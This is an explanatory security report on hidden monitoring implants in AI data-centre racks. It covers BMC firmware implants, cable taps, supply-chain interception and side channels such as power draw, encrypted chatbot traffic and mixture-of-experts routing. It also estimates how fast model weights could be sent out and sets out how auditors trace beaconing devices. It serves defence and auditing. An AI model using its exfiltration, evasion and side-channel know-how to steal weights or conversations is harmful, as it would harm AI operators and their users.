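|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chip on a board | The board's supply | The few connections it touches | Usually another part, such as the BMC | A part missing from the design file or from a reference board |
| Altered connector or plug-in module | The port, if it supplies power | Traffic on one cable | The same cable | An X-ray or a comparison with a trusted unit |
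| Added rack accessory | A socket, USB port or battery | Screen, keystrokes or a console; sometimes traffic | Its own network port or radio | Ordinary visual inspection; an unknown network address |
| Tap on a cable | None to split light; some to read the copy | Traffic on one link | A separate path | Lost light, added delay or a brief outage |
| Altered firmware in a listed part | The part's normal supply | Whatever the part handles | The part's normal connections | Stored code that differs from the maker's release |

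Plug-in modules such as optical transceivers deserve more attention than they usually get, because a technician can swap one in seconds, it already contains electronics, and every bit on the cable passes through it. The US government is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese-made transceivers for data centres, according to OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components* (2026). Rack accessories are easier to spot, but an inspector who finds a labelled box with a tidy cable may assume another team installed it.

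Altered firmware has the clearest advantage for a spy because it needs no new part. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware checks, has warned that an intruder could influence a running AI model through many of the layers beneath it, including management processors and memory controllers (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

Firmware implants are also the only kind in the table with a well-documented case inside a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malicious firmware in the BMCs of HPE servers. According to Moore, it had been in place since about 2020, could wipe the server's disks on command and survived firmware upgrades by simulating their installation. Its known purpose was to destroy data and nobody found it in an AI rack, but it shows that a controller can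 misreport its own firmware version.

### Why fibre is easier to tap than fast copper

Optical fibre carries data as light, and a small piece of glass called a splitter can divert a fixed share of that light into a second fibre. The splitter needs no power and adds almost no delay. If it diverts a fraction *f* of the light, the original link loses −10 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels. That is about 3 decibels if the splitter diverts half the light and about 0.5 decibels if it diverts a tenth. A copy made from a tenth of the light may need amplification before a receiver can read it.

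The splitter still leaves traces. Inserting it normally means disconnecting the fibre, which interrupts the link and should produce an entry in the switch's log. The received light level then stays lower than before, and most data-centre transceivers measure it. A dirty connector or a tight bend can cause the same loss, so the measurement is useful mainly to an operator who recorded the level when the link was new. The splitter only copies the signal, so a receiver must still read, store or forward the copy, and that receiver needs power and a way to get the data out.

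Copper is different because its signal is electrical and, at high speed, very easily corrupted. The newest links inside AI racks carry 224 gigabits per second on each lane, using four voltage levels to send two bits at a time. Each voltage lasts about nine trillionths of a second. A wire attached to the side of such a link would drain and reflect the signal, probably corrupting it. Even without a tap, the channel can lose up to 45 decibels, or all but about 1/30,000 of the original power, according to nacicankaya.

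A tap on fast copper therefore has to receive the signal, reconstruct the data electronically and transmit it again. Chips called retimers already do this to extend the reach of cables, and they constantly draw power and give off heat. Current models add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, roughly as much as 12 metres of extra cable would, on links that are normally no longer than five metres. Standard retimers also have no output for a copy of the data. nacicankaya estimates that a tap built openly, with the manufacturer's help, would take at least a year to reach production. A secret tap on the copper links between a rack's GPUs would be very hard to build.

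The management network is easier to tap than the GPU links. It normally runs over ordinary Ethernet at far lower speeds, and small powered taps for those speeds are common commercial products. An auditor should not take the difficulty of tapping the GPU links as evidence that all the rack's copper is safe.

### Interception in transit

The best evidence that a government has planted implants in shipped equipment comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to journalists. One is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from an internal NSA newsletter. According to Schwartz's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald reported on it in the Guardian in May 2014.

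According to the article, the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to a target and took them to a secret location. Its staff carefully opened the packages, installed "beacon implants", repacked the devices and sent them on to the original buyer. The article called such operations "some of the most productive" that the agency's hacking unit carried out, because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

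One of these buyers was Syria's state telecommunications company, which had ordered equipment for its internet backbone. Several months after the interception, an implant contacted the NSA. The agency then explored the network and discovered that the country's mobile-phone system used the same backbone, which gave it call records and subscribers' locations. Because the implant took months to make contact, a buyer that monitored the new device's traffic for a week before accepting it could easily have missed the implant.

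The Intercept found a second operation in a 2013 slide, in which the NSA intercepted an order of internet-telephone equipment from a manufacturer in China and added beacons to it. According to the slide, analysts had worked out in detail how the target bought its hardware. Defenders therefore have reason to protect order dates, delivery routes and the names of freight companies.

The documents show that a well-funded agency could intercept and alter equipment, and considered it worthwhile. They don't specify whether the Syrian implant was a chip or altered firmware, but at least some of the agency's tools were firmware. A leaked NSA catalogue page describes one that altered the startup firmware of certain Dell servers and that operators could install remotely or by interception. This evidence predates modern AI racks and doesn't show how often any government intercepts equipment today.

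### Two demonstrations of added chips

After Bloomberg's disputed 2018 report about Supermicro, two researchers built their own implants to test whether one could work. One of them, Trammell Hudson, presented his that year at a hacker conference in Germany. It was a small chip on the connection over which a controller reads its stored firmware, with capabilities similar to those Bloomberg had described. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson concluded that such a hardware attack was "definitely possible". He also thought an intruder could reach the baseboard management controller (BMC) without necessarily producing easily recognised network traffic.

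Hudson did not claim to know whether Bloomberg's story was true. His prototype was slightly larger than the component it was meant to imitate and connected to the board through external wires, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*. Anyone who opened the case would have seen it. Hudson reasonably argued that an adversary with access to a chip factory could do much better, but his demonstration did not test concealment.

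In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security firm Foxguard came closer to hiding a component. He soldered a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall, a device that filters traffic between networks, and used the chip to take control of the firewall after it started. His tools cost $190. "I could do this in my basement", he said, according to Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware*.

Elkins showed that skill and money are smaller obstacles than people had assumed. But he had physical access to the one firewall he modified, and each additional device would need its own soldering. Sophos, a security company, noted these limits but added that one firewall in the right place might be enough for a serious intrusion. Neither researcher tried the method on an AI server or established how long such a chip would go undetected under competent inspection or on a well-guarded network.

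### Why add a chip when the controllers are already weak?

Schneier and others have objected that a spy has easier options than adding a chip. A scan published in July 2026 by the data-centre security company Lava supports them. It found 36,872 internet addresses where a BMC answered requests in IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. Of these, 24,650 disclosed a scrambled password before anyone had logged in, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). The flaw, public since 2013, lets an intruder test guesses against the scrambled password without contacting the server again.

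Lava also matched weak passwords to 6,240 responses for blank usernames and common passwords to 2,340 responses for named accounts. Techzine reported that 6,240 controllers "accepted a blank username", which slightly overstates the finding. BTW Media cautioned that the scan, made on 6 May, counted addresses at one moment, not data centres or customers. At least two of the systems belonged to a company that rents out GPUs. Lava worked out their factory-set passwords but did not log in, and the company later fixed the problem.

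The results Moore presented in August are very similar. In his scan, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI requests, and 24,129 of them disclosed a password hash. Another test found 7,614 that accepted an anonymous login and 697 that completed a session with no password. Operators can turn off the settings that cause the last two problems, but the IPMI specification requires hosts to disclose the hash. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports a higher total of about 51,000 devices answering IPMI, but a similar 23,000 to 25,000 that disclosed a password hash.

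Moore also relied heavily on AI models to look for new flaws in the firmware. Over about a month he collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 vulnerabilities, which he grouped into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Most were still unpatched when he spoke. In September runZero disclosed critical flaws in the open-source firmware OpenBMC that could let an intruder bypass the login or gain extra privileges (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*, runZero blog). NVIDIA's researchers had earlier found 18 vulnerabilities in American Megatrends' BMC firmware and written working exploits for nine of them.

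Some exposure is accidental. Many servers have one network socket that the BMC shares with the main computer. If the BMC's settings reset, it can request an address on whatever network that socket uses, including a public one. The operator may still believe the BMC is on a separate management network because the diagram shows it there. Kerner reports that some of the exposed machines hold GPUs worth a million dollars behind a web login with no password. InfoQ (2026) adds that GPU clouds can connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so one weak controller may put many others at risk.

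The objection is correct for most attackers. Someone who can guess a BMC's password over the internet has no reason to bribe a factory worker, and an operator should secure exposed controllers before paying for X-ray inspections.

The argument is weaker for a well-defended site. Operators can patch BMCs and keep them off the internet, and Cloudflare, which runs a large network of its own servers, describes doing both. These measures may keep out a remote intruder, but not an implant that arrives with the hardware. According to a 2007 presentation quoted by The Intercept, the NSA used supply-chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks". The AI companies with the best network security may therefore have more reason than others to worry about tampering.

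Weak controllers also make a small implant more useful. Because the BMC trusts any part on its internal bus, a counterfeit card or second-hand adapter might exploit a flaw that an outside attacker could not reach. An implant that could take over a controller with a network connection would need little computing power of its own. Firmware updates and strict limits on where a BMC can connect help against both dangers and cost far less than inspecting every board.

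## What could a hidden monitoring layer learn and send out?

An implant's location mainly determines what it could learn. One on the management network might read only temperatures and serial numbers, while one on the cable to the disks could copy parts of a model. Sending the data out is a second limit, because a device that can read 800 gigabits per second may be able to transmit only a tiny fraction of that. Encryption hides the contents of many links, but an implant can still learn a good deal from message sizes, timing and power draw.

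### The management controller

An implant in the BMC could collect part numbers, serial numbers, firmware versions and network addresses. An outsider could use these to work out how many GPUs a site has and roughly where it is. The implant could also record a password that an administrator types through the remote console. Encrypting the administrator's connection would not prevent this, because the BMC has to decrypt the keystrokes before passing them on.

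The sensor readings can reveal whether a GPU is training an AI model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari recognised AI training with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of GPU, using the readings that GPUs report about themselves. One reading per second was enough. Their accuracy fell to 43 per cent against one method of disguising the training, but an operator who does not suspect an implant has no reason to disguise the training.

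Similar readings can also give clues about which model is running. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, ran eight public language models and eight vision models on a data-centre GPU and recorded its power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes. Their classifier identified the model's family correctly 95 per cent of the time for language models and 91 per cent for vision models. The test used a short list of known models, most of them far smaller than today's, and the GPU started each run at the same temperature. Accuracy would probably be lower for a spy monitoring an unknown model in a busy rack.

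NVIDIA responded that customers should disable this telemetry for sensitive work. That advice is sensible for a GPU that several customers share, but harder to follow on the management network because the operator needs temperature readings to run the cooling.

A BMC does not normally handle prompts or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But a compromised BMC might load software onto the host and read whatever the host reads. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's protections for data on its H100 GPUs, lists the BMC among the routes an attacker could use to interfere with a GPU's configuration. An implant that did any of this would collect far more information, but it would also leave more traces on the host.

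### The power supply

A sensor on a GPU's power cable can measure how hard the chip is working, which varies with the task, but it cannot read any data. When a model answers questions, its GPUs switch rapidly between reading prompts, generating answers at lower power and standing idle, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). Training produces a different power pattern because each step ends with an update to the model's weights.

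Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how well an outsider could tell these patterns apart. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, question-answering and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The results barely changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 per second, so a spy would not need a fast sensor.

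Kimpson then monitored an H200 continuously. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary question-answering, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Both studies were meant to help inspectors check what AI companies are doing, but a spy could use the same sensor. Kimpson's method first requires recordings of the GPU's normal work, which an implant left in place for months could collect.

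Both experiments measured one GPU on its own cable. A meter in a power shelf measures many GPUs at once, and their power patterns overlap. The evidence is even weaker for whole buildings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for recognising training from a data centre's total power draw, but tests it only on simulated data.

Power should reveal much less about what users are asking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a model's overall chip activity will look very similar whether the questions are about sports or cybersecurity. There is at least one exception, involving models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only the total power draw of a shared GPU to infer the age of a text's author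 while such a model answered unrelated public questions.

The experiment's conditions were narrow. The observer had to send the same public requests repeatedly, calibrate the measurements within the same session and know the model in advance, and the texts were synthetic. The method would be poorly suited to spying on thousands of strangers, but the experiment shows that power draw can reveal some private content.

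### The user-facing link

The user-facing network carries the most readable material for its volume, including whole conversations and administrators' logins. According to nacicankaya, the provider often decrypts users' conversations at an outer edge of its network, before they reach the data centre, so they often enter the building as plain text. An implant behind that point could read them, though some providers encrypt the traffic again for the internal journey.

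Where encryption remains, an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of each message. Chatbots make this worse by streaming. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the service sends each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The usual web encryption, called TLS, adds a roughly constant amount to each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

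Packet sizes can reveal the lengths of the words in a chatbot's response. Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) then tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and trained three kinds of classifier on them. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions to test the classifiers on wordings they had not seen.

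Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A classifier scores 100 per cent if it finds every target conversation without a false alarm, and about 50 per cent here if it guesses. Classifiers scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71 and 84 per cent. Message size was usually much more revealing than timing.

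McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well a spy could find conversations about money laundering if only one in 10,000 concerned that topic. For 17 models, they projected that the spy could catch 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is the study's most alarming result, but it also has the weakest support. For several models, the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic) drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the spy tries to catch half the targets. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 test questions would produce that drop. The 100 per cent figure therefore appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of about that size, which is too small to show how it would perform on millions of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively.

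McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the leak in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length padding to each message. In a test on one model, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five or inserting fake messages gave similar reductions on another model that had resisted the defences. They judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, although it doesn't remove the leak.

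*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. It used language models to reconstruct whole conversations from encrypted traffic, recovering on average about 70 per cent of the information in medical and legal chats. The attacker first had to use the same application to build a library of conversations and their matching traffic, which is easy with a public chatbot but would require an account on a company's internal system.

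Techniques that speed up a model can also leak information about prompts. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so easy passages arrive in bursts. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes research in which an observer used these bursts to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. The observer's accuracy ranged from 78 to 100 per cent across four versions of speculative decoding, but fell to 24 per cent for one of them when the model's answers were more random.

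*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work with 60,000 recorded exchanges. Using only encrypted traffic, the classifier was 97.7 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering. It correctly placed prompts in one of six categories, such as mathematics or code, 76.7 per cent of the time. For teams of AI agents working together, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, and traffic from a single agent still gave some indication of the task type.

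The models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, and every exchange belonged to one of the listed categories. The researchers also assumed that the eavesdropper could tell where each conversation began and ended. That is reasonable for someone listening to one person's Wi-Fi, but an implant inside a data centre may see thousands of users' conversations mixed on a few connections. Traffic analysis is therefore a real danger near the user but a less certain one inside the rack, where an implant may well find plain text and not need it.

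### The storage link

If traffic on the storage network is unencrypted, a tap there could copy a model's weights as a server loads them. No other point in the rack exposes a complete model as clearly.

The traffic comes in bursts. nacicankaya cites figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek showing an average of about 3 gigabytes per second and a peak of 40. A device with enough memory can therefore store what it collects and send it during quiet periods.

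A hidden device with little memory might be able to steal a finished model in pieces, because servers load the same model many times and the device could copy a different piece each time. This would not work for a model still in training, because every saved copy differs from the last.

Encryption would hide the weights but not the size of the transfer. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If a server reads about that much each time it starts a job, an observer can infer the model's approximate size. Regular large writes suggest a training run saving its progress. Someone trying to follow a competitor's plans could learn a lot from these patterns.

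### The accelerator link

During training, GPUs exchange gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) as well as intermediate results. nacicankaya estimates that the links between one group of 256 GPUs and its neighbours can carry about 205 terabits per second.

Most of the intercepted data would look like meaningless numbers to an eavesdropper who did not know which job, model layer and text position it came from. But it isn't worthless. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a participant in a shared AI system reconstructed other people's prompts from the intermediate results it received.

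A much smaller signal may be enough to recover text from some models. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If the experts sit on different GPUs, the traffic between GPUs may show which ones each token used. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tested whether someone could reconstruct the text from this information.

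They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts at each one. There are 35,960 ways to choose four from 32, so the choices for one token can carry at most

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

The researchers estimated that the real figure is at most 206 bits, because the model uses some combinations far more often than others. That is still far more than the 18 bits needed to identify one token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. After training on 100 million tokens, their decoder recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in short passages it had not seen.

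Nuriyev and Kulp gave their decoder a complete and accurate list of the expert choices. They did not extract it from a working link, where the choices would be much harder to separate because GPUs process many users' tokens together. They also tested only passages of 32 tokens and did not try the decoder on other models. The result is a good reason to treat records of expert choices as private, but it doesn't show that a tap on a busy rack could read conversations this way.

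### What encryption hides and what it leaves

In an ordinary server, prompts, answers and weights are unencrypted in the host's memory and on the links to the GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Confidential computing hides much of this data by encrypting it while the machine is using it.

How much a hidden monitoring layer could learn depends on the generation of hardware. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the host processor and the GPU, but leaves the GPU's own memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink. Two papers say that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory too, though neither tested this. Even unencrypted GPU memory would be hard for an implant to reach, because the memory is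 inside the GPU's package and probing it could easily destroy the chip.

Slowdown is no longer a good reason to avoid encryption when running a finished model. On a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent with careful settings and 30 to 40 per cent with poor ones. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. They did not measure traffic between servers, and nacicankaya expects that encrypting it without a large slowdown will require NVIDIA's Rubin generation or later. According to nacicankaya, as of April 2026 Google, Amazon, AMD and others did not encrypt the links between their AI chips, and most advanced AI work ran on unencrypted internal networks.

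Encryption can keep a device attached to a cable from reading the data that passes through it, but it doesn't protect against altered firmware in the component that does the encrypting. If a BlueField network card encrypts the storage traffic, for example, an implant in the card could read the data before the card encrypts it. Confidential computing protects better against this because the processor encrypts the data before it reaches the network card.

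Even when the encryption works perfectly, an observer can still record which machines communicate, when, and how much they send. The BMC still has the inventory and the temperature readings. Power draw also remains visible. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use stayed about the same or fell slightly, so there is no reason to expect encryption to hide how power draw rises and falls during training. NVIDIA evidently takes timing leaks seriously, since it switches off precise GPU timers and profiling tools in this mode to prevent them.

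### How much could get out?

The time needed to send data is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, and two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second.

These figures are for a device that sends continuously at full speed, with no compression, errors or overhead. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the times, and using half a byte would halve them. A device that transmits for only an hour a day, to attract less attention, would take 24 times as long.

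The table applies the same arithmetic to smaller thefts. The assumed sizes are 10 kilobytes for an inventory, 1 kilobyte for a credential such as a password or login key, and 4 kilobytes (about 700 words of English) for a conversation. The power readings are two bytes each, taken seven times a second from all 72 GPUs in a rack. The slowest speed is roughly what researchers have achieved over three metres in a laboratory by making a computer's memory give off radio signals.

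| What leaves | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 8 seconds |
| One conversation | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 32 seconds |
| Location and inventory | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 80 seconds |
| One day of GPU power readings | Under 1 second | 70 seconds | 1.9 hours | 8 days |
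| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years | About 250 years |

A hidden device could send out an inventory or a credential by almost any route. Workload patterns need a little more capacity, but the device could send a summary such as "training began at 14:00" instead of every reading. It could plausibly send conversations at modest speeds too. At 10 megabits per second, a connection can carry about 300 conversations per second if each is 4 kilobytes, and 100 kilobits per second is enough for three.

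An 800 gigabit per second link carries 80,000 times as much data as a monitoring device could send out over a 10 megabit per second connection, so the device would have to discard nearly all of that data or summarise it.

Most of the traffic on the user-facing link is formatting around the text. nacicankaya estimates that 256 older GPUs serving a chatbot would generate about 385,000 tokens per second, which take up 0.77 gigabits per second once the software has wrapped each token in about 250 bytes of formatting. A device that stripped the formatting and sent each token as an 18-bit number would need only about 7 megabits per second for all the answers, and about 8 more for the prompts. A slow outbound link would therefore not protect conversations that the implant can read in plain text.

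A slow connection protects model weights much better than it protects credentials. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief would receive the model long after it was obsolete. At 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte of weights would take nine days, which is feasible, but the device would have to avoid notice on a management network that normally carries far less data. The transfer is quick only at around a gigabit per second or more. A thief with a slow implant would probably do better to steal an administrator's credential, which takes less than a second to send, and use it to copy the weights over the site's own fast connections.

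## How do auditors trace an unexplained outbound connection?

An unexplained outbound connection usually first appears as a line in a firewall log, which records the time, the internal and external addresses, a port number (which indicates the type of service) and the number of bytes transferred. The auditor must work out from this which physical device opened the connection, who runs the machine at the other end, and why the two are communicating.

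### Recording the traffic

Auditors begin by recording the traffic at a point the suspect device doesn't control, because a compromised device may leave its connections out of its logs. They can use a network tap, which copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it, or set a switch to copy everything on one port to another. The switch is more convenient, but it may drop copies when it is busy, and auditors can trust its record only if they trust its software.

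The best single place to record traffic is the cable between the suspect device and its switch, where the device's internal address is visible. At the site's uplink, many devices may share one public address. Recording at both places is better still, because a connection that appears on the device's cable but not at the uplink was either blocked or left the site another way.

In many AI data centres, the obvious place to record traffic is inside the server, where BlueField network cards often run the site's firewall rules on their own processors. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which describes tests of companies that rent out GPUs, reports that in the card's default mode, anyone with full control of the server can also reach the card's processor. Customers who rent whole servers usually have that control. The testers found this access open on at least one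 machine after checking only a handful of providers. Changes to the card's software survive when the operator wipes the server's disks.

An auditor who suspects a server should therefore record traffic at the switch beyond the BlueField card. Switches and routers can be compromised too. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory, warned that state-sponsored hackers were targeting telecommunications companies' large backbone routers. When the suspicion is serious, a passive tap is worth the brief interruption of installing it.

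### Comparing destinations with an allowlist

The auditor then compares each destination with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. On a management network this list can be very short. It might contain a time server, a store of approved firmware and a monitoring server, all inside the building, plus one or two of the vendor's support addresses.

Each entry should also name the devices that may use it. For example, if the operator has turned on NVIDIA's Call Home feature, a connection from a compute server to NVIDIA's support service is expected, but one from a power shelf is not. An entry that covers the whole network would make both look expected.

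SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-66747* recommends tracking when any piece of network equipment first contacts a new destination. In an AI rack, auditors can also compare identical parts with each other. If one of the rack's 18 compute trays contacts an address that the other 17 never use, the auditor should look at that tray first. This comparison would miss an implant that the factory put in every tray.

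### Finding a beacon by its timing

A beacon may be too small to stand out by volume, but its timing can give it away. An analyst lists the times at which one device contacted one destination and measures the intervals between them. The usual measure of regularity is

regularity = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

A lower score means more regular contact. Contacts at exactly equal intervals score 0, contacts at random moments score about 1, and contacts that come in bursts usually score more than 1.

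If a device makes contact every 35 seconds, give or take one second, its score is 1 ÷ 35, or about 0.03. It makes about 2,470 contacts a day. At 200 bytes each, they total about 0.5 megabytes, which a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry in less than half a second. That is too little data to trigger an alarm designed to catch large transfers.

If the network fails for an hour during that day, the single long gap raises the score from 0.03 to about 2, making the beacon look like ordinary bursty traffic. Analysts can avoid this by using the median interval and the typical distance from it, which one gap barely changes.

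Incomplete records can hide the timing of a connection. To save space, some switches record only a sample of packets, such as one in a thousand. If each contact takes three packets, the device in the example sends about 7,400 packets a day, of which the switch would record about seven. Those seven might reveal the destination, but not that the device makes contact every 35 seconds. Management networks carry so little traffic that recording every packet is practical.

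The analyst also needs enough contacts to judge whether their timing is regular. A device that makes contact once a day produces only six intervals in a week, which is weak evidence.

### Finding out who runs the address

The site's DNS logs show which domain name, if any, the device looked up before it connected. Public registration records may show who owns that domain and which company holds the IP address. If the connection is encrypted, the outside server's certificate may name an organisation.

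These records often lead only to a hosting company. Thousands of unrelated customers rent servers from the same cloud provider, so an IP address at Amazon or Alibaba identifies the provider but not the customer. The server's country is also weak evidence of who controls it, because anyone can rent a server abroad.

If the connection is harmless, asking the vendor is often the quickest way to explain it, but the question must be precise. Gridinsoft's *ENDLESSDOORS Backdoor in Zbtlink Routers* advises owners to request a statement about the exact firmware build they have, since an answer about another model or the "latest firmware" doesn't settle the question for that build. An auditor who suspects the vendor can request a full list of the addresses the product contacts, without revealing which one caused concern.

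### Tracing the address to a device

The auditor must also follow the connection inwards to a piece of hardware. This usually means matching several records.

| Record | What it links | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall's address-translation log | The shared public address to one internal address | The firewall may keep it for only a few days |
| Address-assignment (DHCP) log | The internal address to a hardware address at a given time | Devices with fixed addresses do not appear |
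| Switch's forwarding table | The hardware address to a switch port | Entries often expire after five minutes of silence |
| Cabling record | The switch port to a cable and a device | Repairs make it out of date |

The clocks on these systems have to agree, or the auditor may attribute the connection to a device that used the same address an hour earlier. A device that makes contact every 35 seconds stays in the forwarding table, but one that makes contact once a day may appear there for only a few minutes. The operator can capture these brief entries by saving a copy of the table every minute or so.

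A hardware address, or MAC address, normally begins with digits that identify the company that registered them. These can reveal who made a relabelled product, although software can change the address. Auditors also need to explain why two hardware addresses appear on one switch port. The server may share that port with its BMC, or there may be an extra device on the cable.

The last step is to follow the cable by hand, because until then the auditor knows only which port the traffic came from.

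### Reproducing the behaviour

Next, the auditor moves the suspect device to an isolated network and checks whether it still attempts the connection. If it does, the device itself is probably responsible. If it doesn't, another machine may have been sending traffic through the device, or the behaviour may depend on something present only at the original site.

Auditors learn little by connecting a device to an isolated network with nothing else on it. Most internet connections use TCP, in which the two sides exchange opening messages before either sends any data. If no server answers, the recording contains only name lookups and failed connection attempts, so the auditor has to set up a substitute server that answers in place of the real one. Some devices instead use UDP, which has no opening exchange, so their first packet already contains the data.

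Testing hardware in isolation is harder with an AI rack than with a small device. A compute tray needs the rack's power and cooling, so the auditor may have to leave it in place and connect its management port to an isolated switch. If the test finds no unexplained traffic, that is weak evidence that the tray is clean, because an implant could wait for a certain date or stay inactive until it detects a working internet connection.

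### Preserving the evidence and deciding on a cause

The auditor should start saving evidence as soon as the connection looks suspicious, because firewalls overwrite old logs and a restart erases a device's working memory. Gridinsoft advises photographing the labels and recording the model, hardware revision and firmware build. The auditor should also photograph the cables before anyone moves them, save the original network recording, and note who handled the device and when. A sealed unit of the same model is useful for comparison.

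The operator then has to choose between watching the device for longer and cutting it off. Watching may reveal more about what it sends, and blocking it may alert whoever controls the other end. But the device can send a password in less than a second, so cutting it off is usually the better choice. Moving its switch port to an isolated network does this without turning off its power, which would erase its memory.

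Once a case is confirmed, SentinelOne advises blocking the destination at every point along the route and changing any passwords or keys that passed through the device. Staff should block the destination first, because a device that is still connected may collect the new passwords too. They should also search the records of every other device for the same destination, because identical equipment may contain the same software.

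Auditors should decide on a cause only after they have traced the connection. A vendor service should match a manual or a vendor statement about that exact firmware build, and should send roughly what the vendor says it sends. A mistake should be traceable to something specific, such as a changed setting, a test feature left in place or a cable in the wrong socket. To conclude that the cause is an implant, auditors need evidence that somebody added the function on purpose and hid it. Network traffic alone seldom proves this, because a badly designed support tool and a backdoor can send the same packets. Better evidence is usually inside the device, such as a program with a misleading name. If none of these explanations fits, auditors should leave the case open and keep the device off the network.

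### ENDLESSDOORS

A case from August 2026 shows most of these steps in practice, although the implant was firmware in routers rather than a chip added to AI servers. In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, Baines, chief technology officer of the security company VulnCheck, reported that routers from the Chinese brand Zbtlink came with a hidden program that contacted outside servers and ran any command they sent. VulnCheck named the program ENDLESSDOORS.

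VulnCheck had bought one of the routers, a model with 5G and Wi-Fi, on the trading site Alibaba. According to CyberInsider, the researchers noticed two running programs named "kworker" while examining it. Linux, the router's operating system, uses that name for internal tasks and shows them in square brackets. These two had no brackets and were ordinary programs with full control of the router. Their name made them easy to overlook among the genuine tasks.

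The discovery therefore began inside the device and moved outwards to the network, the reverse of a normal traffic audit. Auditors can rarely start inside a BMC, because most BMCs don't let the owner list the programs running on them.

The researchers connected the router to an isolated network and recorded its traffic. The router repeatedly tried to look up a name at a dynamic-DNS service, which lets a customer point a fixed name at a changing IP address. Its firmware also contained an IP address on Alibaba's cloud in Shenzhen. Across all the affected models, Baines found four destinations: two on Alibaba's cloud, in Shanghai and Shenzhen, one at the hosting company Vultr, and one at Jiangsu Dongyun Cloud.

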